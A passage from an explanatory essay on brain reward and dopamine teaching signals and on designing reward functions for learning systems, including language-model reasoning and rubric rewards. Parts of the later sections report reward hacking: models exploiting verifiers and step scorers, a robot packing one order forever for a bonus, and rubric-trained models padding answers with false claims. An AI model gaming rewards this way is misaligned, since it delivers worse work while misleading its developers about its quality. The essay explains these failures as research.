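valence = learned guess + 6 × salt need × salt expected − 10 × pain expected

Salt need is 0 for a rat with normal salt levels and 1 for a salt-deprived one. Suppose a rat can approach the salt lever, approach it across a floor that may shock it, or stay where it is.

| Plan | Learned guess | Salt expected | Pain expected | Valence with normal salt | Valence when salt-deprived |
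|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approach the lever | −3 | 0.8 | 0 | −3 | 1.8 |
| Approach it across the floor | −3 | 0.8 | 0.5 | −8 | −3.2 |
| Stay put | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A salt-deprived rat approaches the lever unless it has to cross the floor, while a rat with normal salt levels stays where it is. Separate predictions let the rat's preferences change immediately, and the single score determines whether it seeks salt or avoids pain.

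In Byrnes's account, the genome supplies the rule that combines several signals into one scalar reward, although the rule's inputs depend on what the animal has learned. The reward depends on the animal's thoughts as well as its surroundings and actions. A hunger striker's wish for freedom needs a positive valence just as the desire to eat does, so the two subsystems are not rival decision-makers, one driven by urges and the other by reason.

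### What remains unproven

Byrnes has withdrawn parts of the theory. After adding his January 2023 notice to *Big picture of phasic dopamine*, he said in a comment that practically everything the essay said about brain anatomy was at least partly wrong. He also rejected its account of how the brain calculates reward prediction errors. The essay had argued that no part of the brain performs TD learning, but the long-term predictor he later proposed is closely related to TD learning. He still mostly stands by the arguments about why supervisory signals and multiple rewards would be useful. In 2024, he revised the anatomy again and removed most of a discussion of different dopamine signals, after the neuroscientist Nathaniel Daw persuaded him that the results of one study he had cited had another explanation.

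Those surviving arguments concern what would help an animal learn, but an animal may lack a mechanism that would help it. Marblestone, who supports the theory, writes in Asterisk that it is "far from validated in its details". He adds that Byrnes has not fully worked out the biology or the algorithms, including how particular social instincts arise from circuits in the steering subsystem. Marblestone thinks that without a more unified map of the brain, testing these ideas would be a somewhat unfocused search. He expects the tests to require large brain-mapping projects and more than a few years of work.

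The claim that most of the brain learns from scratch is also open to dispute. One of Byrnes's readers pointed to newborn opossums, which climb into their mother's pouch and find a teat less than two weeks after conception. The reader doubted that the hypothalamus and brainstem could control this behaviour alone, and the newborns have had almost no time to learn it. Byrnes replied that a newborn could reach the teat by following a smell and changing direction at obstacles. He also cited an experiment in which infant rats suckled normally after surgeons removed their cortex. The experiment supports his view of the cortex, but the rats still had other parts of the learning subsystem.

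The same reader cited a finding that four-month-old babies already match rounded and spiky shapes to different sounds, as adults do. Byrnes answered that even a three-month-old has been awake for about four million seconds, which is plenty of time to learn. The study is weak evidence for either side, because it included only 12 babies and excluded another 13.

An intermediate possibility is that predictors learn but start with some useful connections. A flinch predictor could begin with a crude response to approaching objects and improve with experience. Byrnes doubts that the human brain works this way, though he mentions fruit-fly neurons that might. He argues that it would change little in his theory, because the predictors would still need supervisory signals and learn nearly all of their content.

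## Evidence for several teaching signals in the brain

If innate circuits train many separate predictors, as Byrnes proposes, different parts of the brain should receive different teaching signals. Most of the evidence concerns dopamine. Neurons in the midbrain release it across much of the forebrain, where it changes the strength of connections. Recordings in the 1990s suggested that these neurons broadcast a single reward prediction error. Researchers have since found dopamine neurons that respond to movements, threats or, in songbirds, mistakes in the bird's own song. Some of these findings point to separate signals, but others are compatible with a single reward.

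### One error for the whole forebrain

In 1997, Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague showed that the TD error could explain recordings from monkeys' dopamine neurons. The Transmitter's *Reconstructing dopamine’s link to reward* describes how a light came on before a monkey received a bit of apple or juice. At first, the neurons fired faster when the juice arrived. After training, they responded to the light instead, and their firing dipped if no juice followed.

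Suppose the juice is worth 1 and there is no discounting. Before training, the juice produces an error of 1 + 0 − 0 = 1. After training, the value rises from 0 to 1 when the light comes on, so the light produces an error of 0 + 1 − 0 = 1. The juice then produces an error of 1 + 0 − 1 = 0, and if the juice is left out, the error is 0 + 0 − 1 = −1.

Only 55 to 80% of the neurons in those experiments fitted the pattern, according to *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026). Later studies found the same pattern in other species and tasks, and showed that dopamine can cause learning. A rat that already knows one cue predicts a reward normally learns little about a second cue presented alongside the first, because it already expects the reward. When Steinberg and colleagues (2013) artificially activated dopamine neurons in this situation, rats did learn about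 the second cue.

The anatomy was also consistent with a broadcast signal. Dopamine neurons are relatively few, and the fibres of a single one can branch through about a cubic millimetre of the striatum, a large brain region that helps select actions.

### Neurons that respond to towers and wall patterns

In 2019, Ben Engelhard, Ilana Witten and colleagues published recordings of dopamine neurons in mice doing a more complicated task. The mice ran along a virtual corridor with towers on both sides and got water if they turned towards the side with more towers. As they ran, some dopamine neurons responded to towers on one side, and others to the mouse's position or the direction it was facing. When the water came, most of the neurons responded similarly. Nathaniel Daw, who helped analyse the data, told The Transmitter that he had expected the standard theory to explain the results.

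Lee, Sagiv, Engelhard, Witten and Daw proposed an explanation in 2024 that keeps the scalar reward. In their feature-specific model, the brain describes a situation with N features and estimates its value as a weighted sum:

V = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + w_Nφ_N

Each dopamine neuron receives information about only one feature, and calculates

δᵢ = r/N + wᵢ(γφᵢ′ − φᵢ)

where φᵢ′ is the feature's next value. Adding up these errors gives r + γV′ − V, the ordinary TD error.

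Suppose a mouse's brain uses three features. Tower evidence has a weight of 4, progress along the corridor has a weight of 3, and both features reach 1 by the end. A stripe on the wall has gained a weight of 0.5 by accident, but it is out of sight by then. There is no discounting, and all features fall to 0 after the outcome.

| Event | Tower neuron | Progress neuron | Stripe neuron | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
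| A tower raises the evidence from 0.5 to 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| The stripe comes into view | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A reward of 9 arrives at the end | −1 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| No reward arrives at the end | −4 | −3 | 0 | −7 |

The neurons respond to different things in the corridor, but the reward changes each neuron's response by the same amount, 3. The neurons differ in how much they subtract for the reward the mouse expected. Engelhard's recordings showed the same combination. On average, the 303 neurons responded more to a reward after a difficult choice, when the mouse had less reason to expect one, but the size and even the direction of this effect varied from neuron to neuron.

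The model also predicts that a neuron for towers on the right will respond more when the right has already had more towers than the left. Another tower on the right then makes the mouse's choice more likely to be correct, whereas a tower on the side with fewer makes the answer less clear. The researchers reanalysed the recordings and found this difference, which a purely visual response would not produce.

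Variety among dopamine neurons is therefore not enough to show that the brain has several rewards. If the dopamine from all the neurons mixes before it reaches the connections it changes, this system learns exactly like one with a single scalar error. If it doesn't mix completely, different areas receive errors about different features. An experiment could test for incomplete mixing, because a known cue should then fail to block learning about a new cue whose error goes to a different area.

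Joshua Dudman, a neuroscientist at the Janelia Research Campus, objects that the model matches the general pattern of the data but not the numbers. The model also assumes that dopamine neurons get their features from the striatum, which is still unsettled. *Pre-existing visual responses in a projection-defined dopamine population explain individual learning trajectories* describes visual responses in dopamine neurons that fit the model, but notes that they could instead come from the superior colliculus in the brainstem.

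The model was built to explain differences between neighbouring neurons, and it explains differences between regions less well. Bouchard, Boutin and colleagues (2026) measured dopamine at several sites at once while animals learned what a cue predicted (*Region-specific weighting of sensory intensity and reward prediction error by dopamine signals*). Dopamine mainly followed the reward prediction error in the striatum, but depended more on stimulus intensity in the prefrontal cortex and part of the amygdala.

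### Many time horizons for one reward

Dopamine neurons can also differ in how they value the same reward. In 2025, Masset and colleagues reported that individual dopamine neurons in mice discount future rewards at different rates. A neuron that discounted steeply in one task tended to do so in another, so the rate seems to be a property of the cell.

A range of discount rates preserves information that a single rate would lose. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 three steps away is worth 8.1, the same as a reward of 8.1 on the next step. With γ = 0.5, the first is worth 2.5 and the second is still worth 8.1, so comparing neurons with these two rates shows which reward to expect.

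Sousa and colleagues, also in 2025, found that dopamine neurons in mice differ in their sensitivity to both the size and the delay of a reward. They could use 450 milliseconds of the neurons' response to a cue to reconstruct a map of how much reward might arrive and when. The predicted times were related to when the mice began to act in anticipation.

In terms of general value functions, these neurons help to learn many predictions that share the same cumulant but have different time horizons. An animal could use such a map when its needs change, for instance to choose a small meal soon over a larger one later. But the map covers only one kind of reward and does not separate food from water or safety.

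### A separate error for song

The clearest case of a separate reward comes from songbirds. A young male zebra finch memorises an adult's song and then practises until he can copy it, without being fed for singing well. *Correctness is its own reward* therefore argues that the bird must build an internal reward function, presumably by comparing his own song with the one he memorised.

In 2016, Vikram Gadagkar, Jesse Goldberg and colleagues recorded dopamine neurons in singing finches while playing sounds that distorted a chosen syllable on some renditions. Neurons that project to the song system fired less after a distorted syllable. When the syllable was undistorted, they fired more at the moment the distortion might have occurred. If a clean syllable scores 1, a distorted one scores 0 and the bird expects 0.5, the prediction error is +0.5 for a clean syllable and −0.5 for a distorted one.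 The size of the response also depended on how often the researchers distorted the syllable, as expected if the neurons signal prediction errors.

*Place preference and vocal learning rely on distinct reinforcers in songbirds*, a later paper from the same laboratory, reports that these neurons make up under 15% of the dopamine neurons in the ventral tegmental area, part of the midbrain. Most of the others, which project to other parts of the motor system, carried no information about errors in the song. The experiments also tested whether the same event could affect a bird's song and its preference for a place differently. Flashes of light made finches avoid a place but didn't change their song. Bursts of noise made them change a syllable but attracted them to a place.

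Like Garcia and Koelling's rats, the finches learned different things from different events. But the noise result is harder to explain with one reward. A different step size for each circuit could make noise matter more for singing than for movement, but it couldn't make noise a punishment for one and a reward for the other.

Blocking the signal also impairs learning. *Neural mechanism of dopamine modulating singing related behavior in songbirds* reports that young zebra finches copy their tutor's song poorly if researchers deplete dopamine in Area X, the part of the song system that receives it. Adult Bengalese finches without this dopamine supply change their song less in response to disruptive sounds.

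The song error reflects how well a syllable went, but not whether the pitch should have been higher or lower, so it is a reward signal for one part of the animal rather than a supervisory signal. The separation between signals also depends on the situation. Goldberg told The Transmitter that when a female answers a male's song, the male's dopamine neurons stop responding to water and his own singing and respond to her call instead.

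### Compartments in the fly brain

In fruit flies, the separation is visible in the wiring. Flies learn about odours in the mushroom body, which has 15 compartments on each side of the brain and receives fibres from roughly 20 types of dopamine neuron. Most types supply only one or two compartments. When dopamine reaches a compartment while the fly smells something, it weakens the connections between the neurons that respond to that odour and the compartment's output neurons. Some output neurons promote approach and others promote avoidance.

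Suppose an odour initially activates an approach output and an avoidance output by 1 each, so they cancel out. A shock releases dopamine in the approach compartment and halves that output. The balance becomes 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, so the fly leaves. Sugar instead halves the avoidance output, for a balance of +0.5. A fly that has experienced both has a balance of 0, like an untrained fly, but its outputs are 0.5 each because it has stored two memories that a single value would have merged.

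Fly dopamine neurons also respond to movement, novelty and the fly's internal state, so the differences between them may not all reflect separate rewards. *Models of heterogeneous dopamine signaling in an insect learning and memory center* used a simulated mushroom body to find dopamine patterns that would let it solve various tasks. The simulated dopamine neurons developed diverse responses, but their combined activity contained a reward prediction error. The fly evidence is strongest on where the signals go. Dopamine released in one compartment of the mushroom body can change one memory without changing others, which a signal broadcast to every compartment could not do.

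### Threats and habits in the tail of the striatum

Mammals may have something similar at the back of the striatum, in a region called the tail. Several laboratories have found that dopamine there responds to air puffs and loud sounds but not to rewards. The response is large when a mouse starts to avoid something and shrinks as the avoidance stops. Researchers have therefore suggested that dopamine in the tail carries a threat prediction error. A scalar reward prediction error would instead increase when a mouse unexpectedly received water and decrease when it unexpectedly received an air puff.

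Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025), in *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, found a different signal in the same place, the tail of the striatum. Mice heard a burst of mostly high or mostly low tones and had to choose the left or right port to get water. Dopamine in the tail increased when a mouse moved towards the side opposite the recording site, while dopamine in the ventral striatum, which is lower and further forward, behaved like a reward prediction error.

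This was not simply a movement signal, because it shrank as the mice learned the task, even after the researchers allowed for changes in speed and turning angle. It grew again when they replaced a familiar sound with white noise, so that the mice made a familiar movement in an unfamiliar situation. Unexpectedly large or missing rewards had no significant effect. The signal therefore matches an action prediction error:

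action prediction error = 1 − p(action taken)

Here p is how strongly the tail predicted the action after that sound. Suppose p for turning left after a high tone starts at 0.5. If the mouse turns left, the error is 0.5 whether or not it gets water, and with a step size of 0.5 the prediction rises to 0.75. The next left turn after that tone produces an error of only 0.25.

Such a signal strengthens habits. When Greenstreet and colleagues artificially released dopamine in the tail as mice chose, the mice became more likely over the session to make the same choice after the same sound. The stimulation didn't change the choice on the same trial, and mice neither sought out nor avoided a place where they received it. Releasing dopamine in the tail when the outcome arrived had no significant effect on later choices.

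A learner trained only by this error can't learn the task, because it repeats whatever it already does. In simulation, it kept choosing at random. When the researchers combined it with a system trained by reward prediction errors, the pair learned faster than the reward system alone. The reward system found the right choices, which the habit system then stored. The mice showed a similar sequence. Mice without the tail's dopamine supply learned more slowly and reached a lower peak performance. Silencing neurons in the tail affected choices consistently only once mice were right more than 65% of the time.

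The action prediction error is a supervisory signal because the action the animal took specifies what the circuit should have output. But this target comes from the animal's own behaviour, so it may be wrong. Byrnes's supervisory signals instead come from the steering subsystem, whose innate reactions can correct the learned circuit.

It is not yet clear how the tail uses both kinds of error. Greenstreet and colleagues saw responses in the same mice and region to an expanding dark shape, which mice treat as a threat. However, artificially releasing dopamine there did not seem unpleasant to the mice, even at a higher power than was needed to change their choices. Separate groups of dopamine neurons may carry the two signals. Other researchers have found that genetically distinct groups in the tail respond to threats and to acceleration.

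### Errors about flavours and neutral cues

Some dopamine neurons respond when a reward differs from what was predicted but is no better or worse. Takahashi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Dopaminergic responses to identity prediction errors depend differently on the orbitofrontal cortex*, changed either the number of drops a rat received or their flavour. Dopamine neurons fired more after an extra drop and after a new flavour. If the rat liked both flavours equally, a value function for total reward would have no error to correct after the flavour change.

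Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025) went further in *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains* by removing reward from the first stage of learning. In these experiments, a rat first learns that one neutral cue follows another, and later that the second cue predicts a reward. Many rats then respond to the first cue too, although no reward has ever followed it. Dopamine in two parts of the striatum tracked errors in predicting neutral cues during the first stage and errors in predicting reward during the second.

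These results suggest that dopamine helps the brain learn general value functions, or a model of which events follow which. They don't show that the rats were trying to obtain the neutral cues. Another possible explanation is that animals find surprises rewarding, so a single reward prediction error could respond to neutral events. In 2022, Erin Calipari and colleagues reported that dopamine increased after foot shocks as well as rewards, and most of all after novel stimuli.

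Grove, Hakimi and colleagues (2025), in *A lateralized pathway for associating nutrients with flavors*, identified a dopamine pathway specialised for predicting which foods are nourishing. Signals from the mouth give a first estimate of what a food contains, and slower signals from the gut give a second. The Transmitter's *How the brain learns about the nutrient content of food* (2026) describes how dopamine increases in the left basolateral amygdala in the minute after eating, once the gut has responded.

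This is in some ways the reverse of a taste aversion. A signal from inside the body trains the animal's response to a flavour, through a pathway outside the usual dopamine targets. This makes it more plausible that particular associations have their own channels, and malaise neurons would be another candidate for such a channel. But a minute is far shorter than the hours that can separate a meal from an illness.

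### Is it a temporal-difference error at all?

Some researchers think even the classic dopamine signal is not a TD error. In 2022, Huijeong Jeong, Vijay Namboodiri and colleagues proposed a model called ANCCR (adjusted net contingency for causal relations), in which dopamine marks an event as meaningful and prompts the animal to look back for its cause. The animal learns which cues tend to come before a reward and uses this to work out which cues predict one.

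ANCCR predicted dopamine better than the standard model did in 11 experiments. For example, the standard model predicted that the dopamine response would shrink as mice repeatedly received sugar at unpredictable times, but the response grew. Namboodiri also objects that the standard model requires an animal to track the time since every cue that might turn out to matter, which he considers impossible.

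*Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning* (Qian, Burrell and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment designed to distinguish between the two theories. Thirsty mice learned that odour A led to water 75% of the time and odour B never did. On 40% of trials, there was no odour and no water. The researchers then gave one group water on 75% of these blank trials. Another group received the same extra water, but always after a third odour, C.

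A common measure of how well odour A predicts water is the difference between the chance of water with it and without it. This difference fell to 0.75 − 0.5 = 0.25 in both groups, but only the mice that received water without warning licked less after odour A. Their dopamine response to the odour also fell much more than that of the mice that smelled odour C first.

The TD error explains this through the value of waiting for the next trial. When an odour appears without a reward, the error is the value after the odour minus the value just before it. If odour A is worth 0.75 and waiting is worth 0.1, the error is 0.65. If unannounced water raises the value of waiting to 0.4, the error falls to 0.35, even though odour A predicts water as well as before. When odour C announces the extra water, there is a longer delay between the moment before the odour and the water, so the value of waiting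 rises less.

ANCCR predicts a similar drop in both groups, because the cues and rewards occur at similar overall rates. Qian and colleagues tried 21,000 combinations of its settings, and none reproduced the result.

The TD model's success depends on how it represents the wait. A version that did not represent the wait predicted no change in either group, and one that timed it perfectly predicted a drop in both. The best version assumed that the longer mice wait, the more confident they become that the next trial is about to start. Namboodiri has warned that with this much freedom, the theory could fit almost any data. Qian and colleagues partly answered this by training neural networks to predict value from the odours and rewards alone. The networks developed a similar representation of the wait and reproduced the dopamine results.

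Joe Paton, a neuroscientist at the Champalimaud Foundation, repeated tests from Jeong's study and found that reward prediction error models could explain most of the data. Namboodiri replies that no single version of these models explains all of it. Dudman and Luke Coddington favour a third theory, in which dopamine sets how fast an animal learns. They point out that dopamine neurons usually still respond to a reward that a trained animal fully expects.

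Later evidence strengthens the case for a TD error. *Reward-learning algorithm hardwired into dopamine circuit* (Mesa, 2026) reports on work released in October 2025 by Naoshige Uchida's laboratory, which also ran Qian's experiment. When the researchers stimulated certain neurons in the striatum of mice, dopamine neurons fired in a burst and then fell quiet. The delayed drop roughly subtracts the value a moment ago from the value now, as the TD error requires. The drop also occurred in untrained mice, so the wiring seems to exist before the animal learns anything. Namboodiri says the result doesn't rule out ANCCR, which involves a similar subtraction.

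This dispute is mostly about dopamine in the ventral striatum, where the signal looks most uniform. Qian and colleagues got similar results at all six sites they recorded there. A TD error for one scalar reward may well correctly describe the signal in that region while other regions receive different signals, as Greenstreet's recordings from the ventral striatum and the tail of the striatum suggest.

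### What each finding supports

| Finding | What it supports |
|---|---|
| Monkeys' dopamine neurons respond to unexpected juice and the light that predicts it | One error for one reward |
| Neurons in the virtual corridor respond to different features | A distributed code for one reward is enough |
| Neurons differ in time horizon and sensitivity to reward size | Several predictions of one reward |
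| Song errors go to the finch's song system | Several rewards |
| Dopamine neurons supply separate compartments in the fly | Several rewards, at least for sugar and shock, though a distributed code may explain some of the variety |
| Dopamine in the tail of the striatum responds to threats | Several rewards or several supervisory signals |
| Dopamine in the tail carries action prediction errors | Several supervisory signals, with targets set by the animal's own actions |
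| Dopamine responds to errors about flavours and neutral cues | Several predictions, unless surprise is itself rewarding |
| Gut signals release dopamine in the left amygdala | Several rewards or several supervisory signals |
| Unannounced water weakens the response to an odour | One error for one reward in the ventral striatum |

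## The cost of specifying many signals

If the brain has several teaching signals, evolution had hundreds of millions of years to adjust them. An engineer who builds a learner with many channels has to make at least four decisions for each one. The table shows these decisions for a channel that signals illness.

| Decision | A reasonable choice | What a bad choice could do |
|---|---|---|
| What the channel measures | Nausea | If it measured any discomfort, sore feet would put the animal off its last meal |
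| What time span it covers | Several hours | With a limit of one minute, most food poisoning would teach the animal nothing |
| Which part of the learner it trains | Predictions about food | The animal could get worse at spotting berries instead of learning to avoid them |
| How it combines with other channels | Expected sickness counts against hunger | The animal could starve, or eat poison |

Some designs need fewer decisions. A vector-valued reward can train a single agent, so the designer doesn't have to choose which circuit receives each component. A general value function that never influences an action doesn't have to be weighted against other signals, although UNREAL's extra tasks still needed weights because they shared a network.

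The number of possible conflicts grows faster than the number of channels, because n channels form n(n − 1)/2 pairs. Ten channels form 45 pairs and 20 form 190. Even 300 of Byrnes's thought assessors would form 44,850. Most of these pairs never conflict. For example, a circuit for goosebumps and one for digestive enzymes rarely compete for anything. A weighted sum of ten channels needs only nine ratios to settle all 45 trade-offs, but the designer still has to find ratios that give acceptable results in all 45.

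### A change of units

Suppose a warehouse robot earns 1 point for each parcel it delivers and loses 0.1 points for each watt-hour of energy it uses. An engineer then replaces the energy meter with one that reports kilojoules but leaves the weight at 0.1. One watt-hour is 3.6 kilojoules, so the robot now loses 0.36 points for each watt-hour.

| | Parcels | Energy | Total with the old meter | Total with the new meter |
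|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast route | 12 | 40 Wh (144 kJ) | 8 | −2.4 |
| Slow route | 9 | 20 Wh (72 kJ) | 7 | 1.8 |

The robot switches to the slow route and delivers a quarter fewer parcels. Once it has learned the new readings, it predicts both signals accurately, so the problem doesn't show up in its prediction errors. Multiplying the whole reward by 3.6 would not have changed its choice, because the faster route would still have scored higher, 28.8 to 25.2. The choice changes when only the energy term is multiplied, by any factor above 1.5.

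A channel's time horizon can also change how much the channel counts. With a discount factor of γ, a steady signal of 1 per step adds up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ is 0.9 and 100 when γ is 0.99. An engineer who raises one channel's γ from 0.9 to 0.99 to catch delayed effects therefore makes its steady signals count ten times as much, unless they also lower its weight.

### How people get rewards wrong

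Engineers make serious mistakes even when a reward function has only a handful of terms. In *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, the computer scientist Brad Knox tests reward functions for self-driving cars by comparing a car that crashes halfway to its destination with one that never leaves its parking space. If the first car earns 1 point for each of the four stretches of road it covers before crashing and loses 1 point for the crash, its total is 3, while the parked car gets 0. Knox and his colleagues could apply the test to nine published reward functions, and seven gave the crashing car the higher total.

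Putting the outcomes in the right order isn't enough. In another of Knox's examples, a successful trip is worth 10, staying parked 0 and a crash −50. A car that crashes on one trip in ten averages

0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−50) = 4

so it still does better than a parked car. For the car to stay parked whenever the risk of a crash is above one in a million, the penalty would have to be about 10 million.

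Designers usually find their weights by trial and error. They train an agent, watch what it does and adjust the reward. In Knox's survey of 24 experts, 92% had designed their latest reward function this way. All eight self-driving teams that described their process for Knox et al.'s *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) had also used trial and error. Knox warns that this can fit the reward to one learning algorithm, so that it may do worse with another.

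Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, measured how hard it is to set reward weights. They asked 11 practitioners with advanced degrees to set eight weights for Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft that must land between two flags. The participants watched pairs of video clips and learned which landing an expert preferred in each pair. Six of them also saw a score for how well their weights agreed with the expert's preferences. For example, if a reward function orders 12 of 15 pairs as the expert does and reverses the other 3, the score is (12 − 3)/15 = 0.6.

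Agents landed on the pad 63% of the time when trained on rewards from participants who saw the score, and 20% of the time when trained on rewards from those who didn't. The groups were small and their results varied widely, but participants in both adjusted their weights many times, on average 44 with the score and 50 without it.

Another common mistake is to reward a step towards the goal as if it were a goal itself. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows that even a small reward of this kind can be disastrous. In a version of the paper's example, a robot waits for an order, which has a 1% chance of arriving at each step. It then packs the order, for a reward of −1, and delivers it, for a reward of 100. The cycle takes about 102 steps and earns 99, or 0.97 per step.

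Suppose the designer replaces the penalty of 1 for packing with a bonus of 5, to help the robot learn. A robot that keeps delivering now averages 105/102, or about 1.03 per step. A robot that packs the same order forever gets 5 per step, so the robot learns to do that instead. Under the original reward, this behavior loses 1 per step, which is the worst possible result.

### The bitter lesson

In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, Richard Sutton argued that general methods that use growing computing power eventually beat methods built around human knowledge. AlphaZero, which learned from a reward for winning, is a good example. Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, apply the lesson to rewards for intermediate steps, which tend to build in people's ideas about how to do a task. On this view, a designer who adds reward channels adds more of these ideas, and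 the learner would do better without them.

Byrnes anticipated the objection in *Big picture of phasic dopamine*. He replies that, for animals, we should care more about how fast they learn and less about how well they eventually perform. An animal that gets eaten can't start over the way a program playing Pac-Man can.

A simple calculation shows how both can be right. Suppose a learner wants to know how much a new technique helps. A hand-built channel gives an answer that is off by b on average, because the designer misunderstood something, and varies with a standard deviation of s. The final outcome has no such bias, but it depends on many other things and varies by a larger amount, S. After n trials, the average squared errors are

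hand-built channel: b² + s²/n

final outcome: S²/n

and they are equal when n = (S² − s²)/b². With b = 1, s = 2 and S = 10, that is 96 trials. The channel is more accurate before then, and the final outcome is more accurate afterwards, because more data reduces noise but not bias.

A rat that has fallen ill once is far below any such threshold, while a program that plays millions of games of Go is far above it. The threshold also depends on the channel's bias, and rises to 9,600 trials if that bias is only 0.1. The bitter lesson should therefore be the better guide when failures do little harm, attempts are plentiful and the final outcome is easy to check. Byrnes's argument should be the better guide when failures are very harmful or rare and the designer, or evolution, has had the chance to make the channel accurate. Neither settles what to do when nobody can measure the final outcome reliably.

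### A reward for each step or one for the answer

Language models that solve mathematical problems are a good test, because researchers can reward either the final answer or each step of the reasoning. According to *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (Palandye, Glick and Kaul, 2026), Uesato and colleagues found in 2022 that rewarding only final answers took less labelling but often produced unreliable reasoning, and that feedback on each step greatly reduced reasoning errors.

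The following year, Lightman and colleagues had people mark every step in a model's solutions as right or wrong. They used the marks to train a second model, a verifier, to judge candidate solutions. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) reports that performance was about 8% better than with a verifier trained on final answers. But the verifier only had to judge finished solutions. Training a model to maximise a verifier's score also rewards it for finding solutions that the verifier wrongly scores highly.

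DeepSeek's researchers tried rewarding individual reasoning steps while developing R1, but gave it up. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) lists their reasons. They found it hard to define a step in general reasoning and to judge whether a given step was correct. They also found that a model that scores steps inevitably gets exploited, and that retraining it adds work. The first three are problems of specification, and retraining is the work of repairing such a problem.

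R1-Zero, the first version, instead learned from simple rules that checked whether the answer was correct and in the right format, as *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes. The full R1 had more signals, including a reward for sticking to a single language, which made its reasoning easier to read but slightly worse. The researchers added a learned reward for human preferences only in the last stage, when the model could already reason well.

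Rewarding only the final answer works if the model sometimes gets it right. If it has a 30% chance on each attempt, 16 attempts will almost always include a success. At 1%, all 16 will fail about 85% of the time, and the model then can't learn anything from the final answers. This is one reason step rewards may help a weak model more than a strong one.

Palandye and colleagues trained a very small model, with 0.5 billion parameters, on school mathematics problems. They compared its steps with those in worked solutions and mixed the two rewards in different proportions:

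reward = λ × share of steps correct + (1 − λ) × answer correct

| Weight on steps (λ) | Correct answers | Valid reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.7% | 22% |
| 0.9 | 61.1% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 57.4% | – |
| 0.1 | 49.3% | – |
| 0 | 53.8% | 40% |

Step rewards alone produced the most correct answers and the least valid reasoning. Despite a penalty for excessive length, the model wrote long solutions that sometimes contradicted themselves. Adding a small weight on the answer lowered accuracy by 2.6 percentage points but made the reasoning much more coherent, at least in the 45 questions sampled to judge it. Giving steps a small weight worked less well than giving them none. A reward's weight also doesn't always determine its influence, because the training method rescales the rewards within each group of attempts. If every answer in a group is wrong, a step score with a weight of 0.1 has as much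 influence as one with a weight of 1.

This doesn't show that DeepSeek was wrong, because DeepSeek was training a far larger model on problems where nobody had written out the steps. The school problems came with worked solutions, which already defined a correct step.

Theory suggests that rewarding each step has no large built-in advantage over rewarding only the final outcome. In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) proved that learning from outcomes is statistically no harder than learning from steps, up to factors that grow polynomially with the number of steps. The proof assumes that the data cover the relevant situations well. The polynomial factors can matter in practice. If the factor were the square of the number of steps, it would be 10,000 for a 100-step solution.

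Jia and colleagues also showed that step rewards don't have to come from humans. A step can earn the amount by which it raises the chance of eventual success. If a model reaches a correct solution in 40% of attempts from just before a step and 70% from just after it, the step earns 0.3. This method doesn't require anyone to define good reasoning, but it does require many extra attempts. Estimating the chance of success at ten points in one solution, with 20 attempts at each, takes 200 extra completions. *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL* (2026) points out that a robot generally can't do this, because no one can restore the world to its state after each step. The paper proposes another way to learn step rewards from final success.

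Researchers are still looking for signals that are both reliable and detailed. *VeriGate* (2026) describes a choice between a reliable signal that gives little information about individual steps and a detailed one that may be biased. It tries to add step scores without losing the reliability of checked answers.

### Rubrics

Many tasks, such as giving medical advice or writing a report, have no reference answer to check against. For these tasks, developers increasingly use a rubric, which is a list of criteria for each question. A language model judges whether an answer meets each criterion, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. A rubric is therefore a set of reward signals combined in a weighted sum, and its author has to think of everything that matters.

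Suppose a rubric for a question about a headache gives 4 points for naming the likely cause, 3 for explaining when to see a doctor, 2 for listing side effects and 1 for mentioning alternatives. A short, accurate answer that leaves out the alternatives scores 9 out of 10. A rambling answer that covers all four but contains two false claims scores 10, because the rubric has no criterion for false claims or length.

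*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found this pattern in practice by comparing a model before and after training. Strong judges preferred the trained model's answers when they used the rubric, but the original model's when they judged overall quality without it. Better judges couldn't fix this, because the strong judges were already applying the rubric correctly. The rubric rewarded complete coverage more directly than it penalised long-windedness, irrelevance and factual errors.

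*Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes randomly leaving out some criteria during training, so that a model can't rely on a simple template. This makes a fixed rubric harder to exploit, but it wouldn't help with the headache question. The rambling answer meets every criterion, so it scores at least as well as the accurate one whichever criteria remain.

Other methods change the rubric itself. *RubricArmor* (2026) looks for defects and repairs them before training starts. *MetaRubric* (2026) uses the model's errors during training to revise the criteria and their weights, while keeping the original rubric's requirements. These methods can catch what the rubric's author missed, but the specification then needs maintenance.

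### Building a reward from comparisons

People often find it easier to choose between two outcomes than to put a number on each. In August 2026, Shi and Knox proposed a procedure that uses such choices to help non-experts write a reward function.

The designer starts by listing objectives and asking why each one matters. For a taxi, avoiding tolls and saving fuel both matter because they reduce cost, so the designer replaces both with cost, measured in dollars. Next, an algorithm uses a diagram of cause and effect to look for the cheapest set of measurements that accounts for all the objectives. For example, if trip time and jerky driving were the only causes of passenger dissatisfaction, the designer could measure those instead of surveying passengers.

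Finally, the procedure finds the weights by asking questions that divide the remaining possibilities roughly in half. Suppose a passenger values an hour at somewhere between $0 and $64. The procedure asks whether the passenger would pay $32 to save an hour, then $16 or $48 depending on the answer. After six answers, it has narrowed the value to a range of $1. With n terms, the number of questions grows in proportion to

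n log(nR/ε)

where R is the size of the initial range and ε is the acceptable error. For ten terms, a range of 1 and an error of 0.01, this comes to roughly 100 questions with logarithms to base 2, although the formula leaves out a constant factor.

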